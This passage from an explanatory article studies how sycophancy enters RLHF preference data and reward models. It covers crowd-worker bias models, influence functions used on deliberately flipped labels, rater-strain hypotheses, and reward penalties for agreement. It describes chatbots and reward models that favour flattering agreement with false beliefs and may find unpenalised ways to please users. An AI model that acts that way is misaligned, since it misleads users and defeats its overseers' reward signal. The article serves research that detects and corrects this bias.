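The model's answers are right on 69% of pairs, while the truthful worker's answers alone would be right on 93%. When the other four workers agree with each other and the truthful worker disagrees, the model assigns a probability of more than 99.99% to the four workers' answer, which is right in only 13% of those cases.

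Now suppose that only the fifth worker is sycophantic, and that the other four always choose the correct answer in the disputed 30%. The recorded choices have the same pattern as before, with four workers on one side and one on the other, so the model gives the same estimates:

| | Each of the four | The fifth worker |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy if the four are sycophantic | 63% | 93% |
| True accuracy if only the fifth is sycophantic | 93% | 63% |
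| Dawid-Skene estimate in both cases | 93% | 62% |

The model flags whichever worker disagrees with the majority, so it correctly flags a lone sycophant but also wrongly flags a lone truthful worker.

A check of the model's fit would detect that something is wrong. Under the fitted model, the four should agree with each other against the fifth on 29% of pairs, but they do so on 35%, a difference that would be clear after a thousand pairs. However, the mismatch is the same whichever side is sycophantic, so the requester can't use it to decide whom to believe. The earlier test that compares agreement within groups of four workers finds no mismatch here, because any four of these workers include at least three with the same bias.

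A milder bias can go undetected if all the workers share it. If all five workers independently chose the agreeable false answer 60% of the time in the disputed pairs, each would be right on 75% of all pairs. The three-worker formula would rate them all at 84%, so none would stand out. As with a shared machine suggestion, errors with a common cause would inflate the model's accuracy estimates.

### Why changing the labels does not help

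The Dawid-Skene error-rate table cannot show a bias toward agreeable answers. Its rows are "the left response is better" and "the right response is better", and shuffling puts the agreeable answer on each side equally often. Even if the requester knew every right answer, a sycophantic worker's table would show 63% correct in both rows. A worker who clicks at random on two-thirds of pairs, and reads the rest and gets 90% of them right, would have nearly the same table.

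The requester could instead record whether each worker chose the response that agrees with the user or the one that corrects the user. Someone would have to identify which is which, and this isn't always easy because a response can support a user's claim by leaving out an objection. But these labels would show a preference for agreement. If the user is right in the other 70% of pairs, the four sycophantic workers choose the agreeing response 93% of the time, compared with 63% for the truthful worker.

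These figures still don't show who is biased. If users are right 70% of the time, a perfect worker would choose the agreeing response on 70% of pairs, and the four are too agreeable. If users are always right, a perfect worker would choose it every time, and the fifth is wrongly contradicting users. Both situations can produce identical records, so a Dawid-Skene model fitted to the new labels would give the same explanation for both and be wrong about at least one. The requester needs another source to find out whether the users' claims are true.

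### Comparing choices when correctness is held fixed

With that information, the requester can separate a preference for agreement from a preference for correct answers. One way is to adapt Sharma and colleagues' regression to individual workers:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = c × (difference in correctness) + g × (difference in agreement)

Here *P* is the probability that the worker chooses response A, and each difference compares A with B. The weight *c* shows how strongly the worker favours correct responses, and *g* shows how strongly they favour agreement when correctness is equal. The data must include enough pairs in which one response is more correct and the other agrees more, or in which the two differ in only one of these respects. If the agreeing response were always the correct one, no regression could separate the two weights.

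The method therefore needs outside judgements of how correct each response in a pair is and how far it agrees with the user. Language models can supply both cheaply, as GPT-4 did for Sharma and colleagues. But if the language model tends to rate answers that agree with the user as correct, the regression will attribute some of the workers' sycophancy to good judgement.

A mild bias toward agreement is much easier to measure across a crowd than in one worker. Suppose a worker chooses the agreeing response in 56% of pairs where both responses are equally correct. The requester would need about 280 such pairs from that worker for the six-point difference from 50% to reach two standard errors. If 200 workers judged ten such pairs each, the standard error for the crowd's average would be about one point. The requester could therefore learn that the crowd rewards agreement without knowing which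 workers do it most.

Extreme cases are easier to detect. The four sycophantic workers would score zero on ten gold questions that each set an agreeable false answer against a correct one. The requester has to look for such questions deliberately. A reward model that has already learned to favour agreement may assign high confidence to the wrong answer, so using its confidence to choose gold questions could put the bias into the answer key.

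### Tracing a bias to individual labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, look for labels that make a reward model worse at a small set of trusted comparisons. An influence function estimates what would happen to the model's errors on the trusted set if one training label counted for slightly more. It avoids having to retrain the model once for every label:

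influence = −vᵀ H⁻¹ t

The vector *t* is the gradient of the model's loss on the training label, and *v* is the gradient of its loss on the trusted set. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the model's parameters would move. A positive result means that the label increases the model's loss on the trusted set, which makes the label suspect.

In one test, Min and colleagues reversed 4.17% of the labels in a set of 15,000 HH-RLHF comparisons to favour the response that language models had rated as more sycophantic. Their trusted set had 171 comparisons in which the preferred response was helpful and objective. In a similar test, they reversed labels to favour longer responses.

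The method's AUC, the chance that it ranks a reversed label as more suspicious than an untouched one, was 0.711 for sycophancy and 0.8 for length. Other scoring methods reached about 0.6. At the same rate of false alarms, it found 14.8 percentage points more of the sycophantic labels than GPT-4o did. Agreement with a user depends on context, which probably makes it harder to detect than length.

An AUC of 0.711 is too low to justify deleting labels automatically. If the scores of both kinds of label follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 10% of the untouched labels would catch about 31% of the reversed ones. In the test data, it would flag more than 1,600 labels, of which about 190, or 12%, would be reversed. A reviewer checking the flagged labels would still find nearly three times as many reversed ones as in a random sample of the same size.

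The method could also detect bias that nobody planted. A search for length bias in the original HH-RLHF labels picked out the 100 most suspicious, and people judged 47 of them to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. This result for length bias doesn't establish that the method finds natural sycophancy equally well.

The method gets its outside knowledge from the trusted set, so the choice of comparisons matters. As few as 50 could be enough, but when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the AUC was only 0.620. The people who build the set must also be able to recognise a sycophantic answer. If they share the crowd's taste for such answers, the method will flag the truthful worker's labels. A requester who knows which worker gave each label could average the influence scores for each worker, but Min and colleagues tested only individual labels.

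### Looking for changes in the raters

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that workers who spend long periods judging distressing material may come to favour responses that validate the user immediately and without conditions. They have no data from raters. This preference differs slightly from rewarding agreement with a false belief, since a response can comfort someone without endorsing anything they said.

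A larger crowd would not remove a bias towards validating responses caused by strain on workers. If strain affects a share *f* of the judgements and raises the chance of choosing the validating response by *δ*, the average chance of choosing it rises by *f* × *δ*. With 20% of judgements affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47. Adding more workers under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 53% more precise. Testing the reward model on further labels from the same workers wouldn't reveal the problem, because those labels would contain the same shift.

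An audit would look for choices that change with working conditions. For example, a worker might favour validating responses more often late in a session or after many prompts about self-harm, and several workers might change at once when the platform changes its rules. The auditor would need worker identities, timestamps, records of earlier tasks and a way to account for changes in the prompts. Companies rarely publish such records. Even with them, an audit can find only preferences that vary, so it would miss workers who favour flattery consistently.

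### Reward models with a separate term for sycophancy

A developer can also leave the labels unchanged and adjust the reward model's scores. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a chatbot more sycophantic than it was originally. It subtracts a penalty from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, where people prefer agreement by 55% to 45%, the penalty is 0.2, equal to the difference in scores, and the trained model would agree 20% of the time however strong the training pressure.

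To use the penalty, a developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and know which users' beliefs are false. If the developer applied it to every prompt, the chatbot would also lose reward for agreeing with people who are right. The chatbot may also learn flattering phrases that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty is optimal in their mathematical model but don't test it on a chatbot.

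In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) treat sycophancy as one of many criteria for scoring responses. They turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores a response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers first estimated the weights from rankings by three open models, then changed individual weights by hand.

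Rankings by one of the three models, Gemma 3 12B, produced a positive weight for sycophancy, even though the principles it had been told to follow discourage it. The weight was near zero for the second model and negative for the third. These weights made the unwanted incentive visible, whereas an ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference from Gemma's rankings without a number that showed it.

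Gaebler and colleagues then penalised sycophancy and trained each model on the responses that scored highest. To measure the result, they asked the models to rate the same text on a five-point scale, both after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for poems and mathematical solutions, which the training had included, and for arguments, which it had not. Some difference remained, partly because the grading was imprecise. The researchers selected from a fixed set of responses, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model under continuous reinforcement learning would find ways to please the user without being penalised.

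A separate criterion is plausibly needed because sycophancy is hard to remove from a reward model afterwards. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including several of the best available, and found sycophancy in them. For simpler biases, such as one related to length, they compared the model's internal activity on responses with and without the feature it favoured, then removed the direction in that activity that separated the two. This reduced the bias without significantly lowering overall accuracy. Sycophancy resisted simple corrections of this kind, perhaps because it is hard to separate from qualities that people are right to reward.

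To assess sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues' grader compares a response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance changes. This needs no answer key, but the developer must decide that such a change is undesirable and rely on the grader to detect it. Sometimes a change is reasonable, because a user's opinion can contain information.

A requester could apply the same idea to workers, though none of these studies tried it. Some workers, chosen at random, would see a pair of responses with the user's opinion in the prompt, and the others would see the same pair without it. If 65% chose one response when the opinion favoured it and 50% chose it when the opinion was hidden, the opinion would have raised that response's share by 15 percentage points. Both responses would have to make sense with or without the opinion. The comparison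 would miss workers who share the user's false belief, because they would choose the false answer either way.
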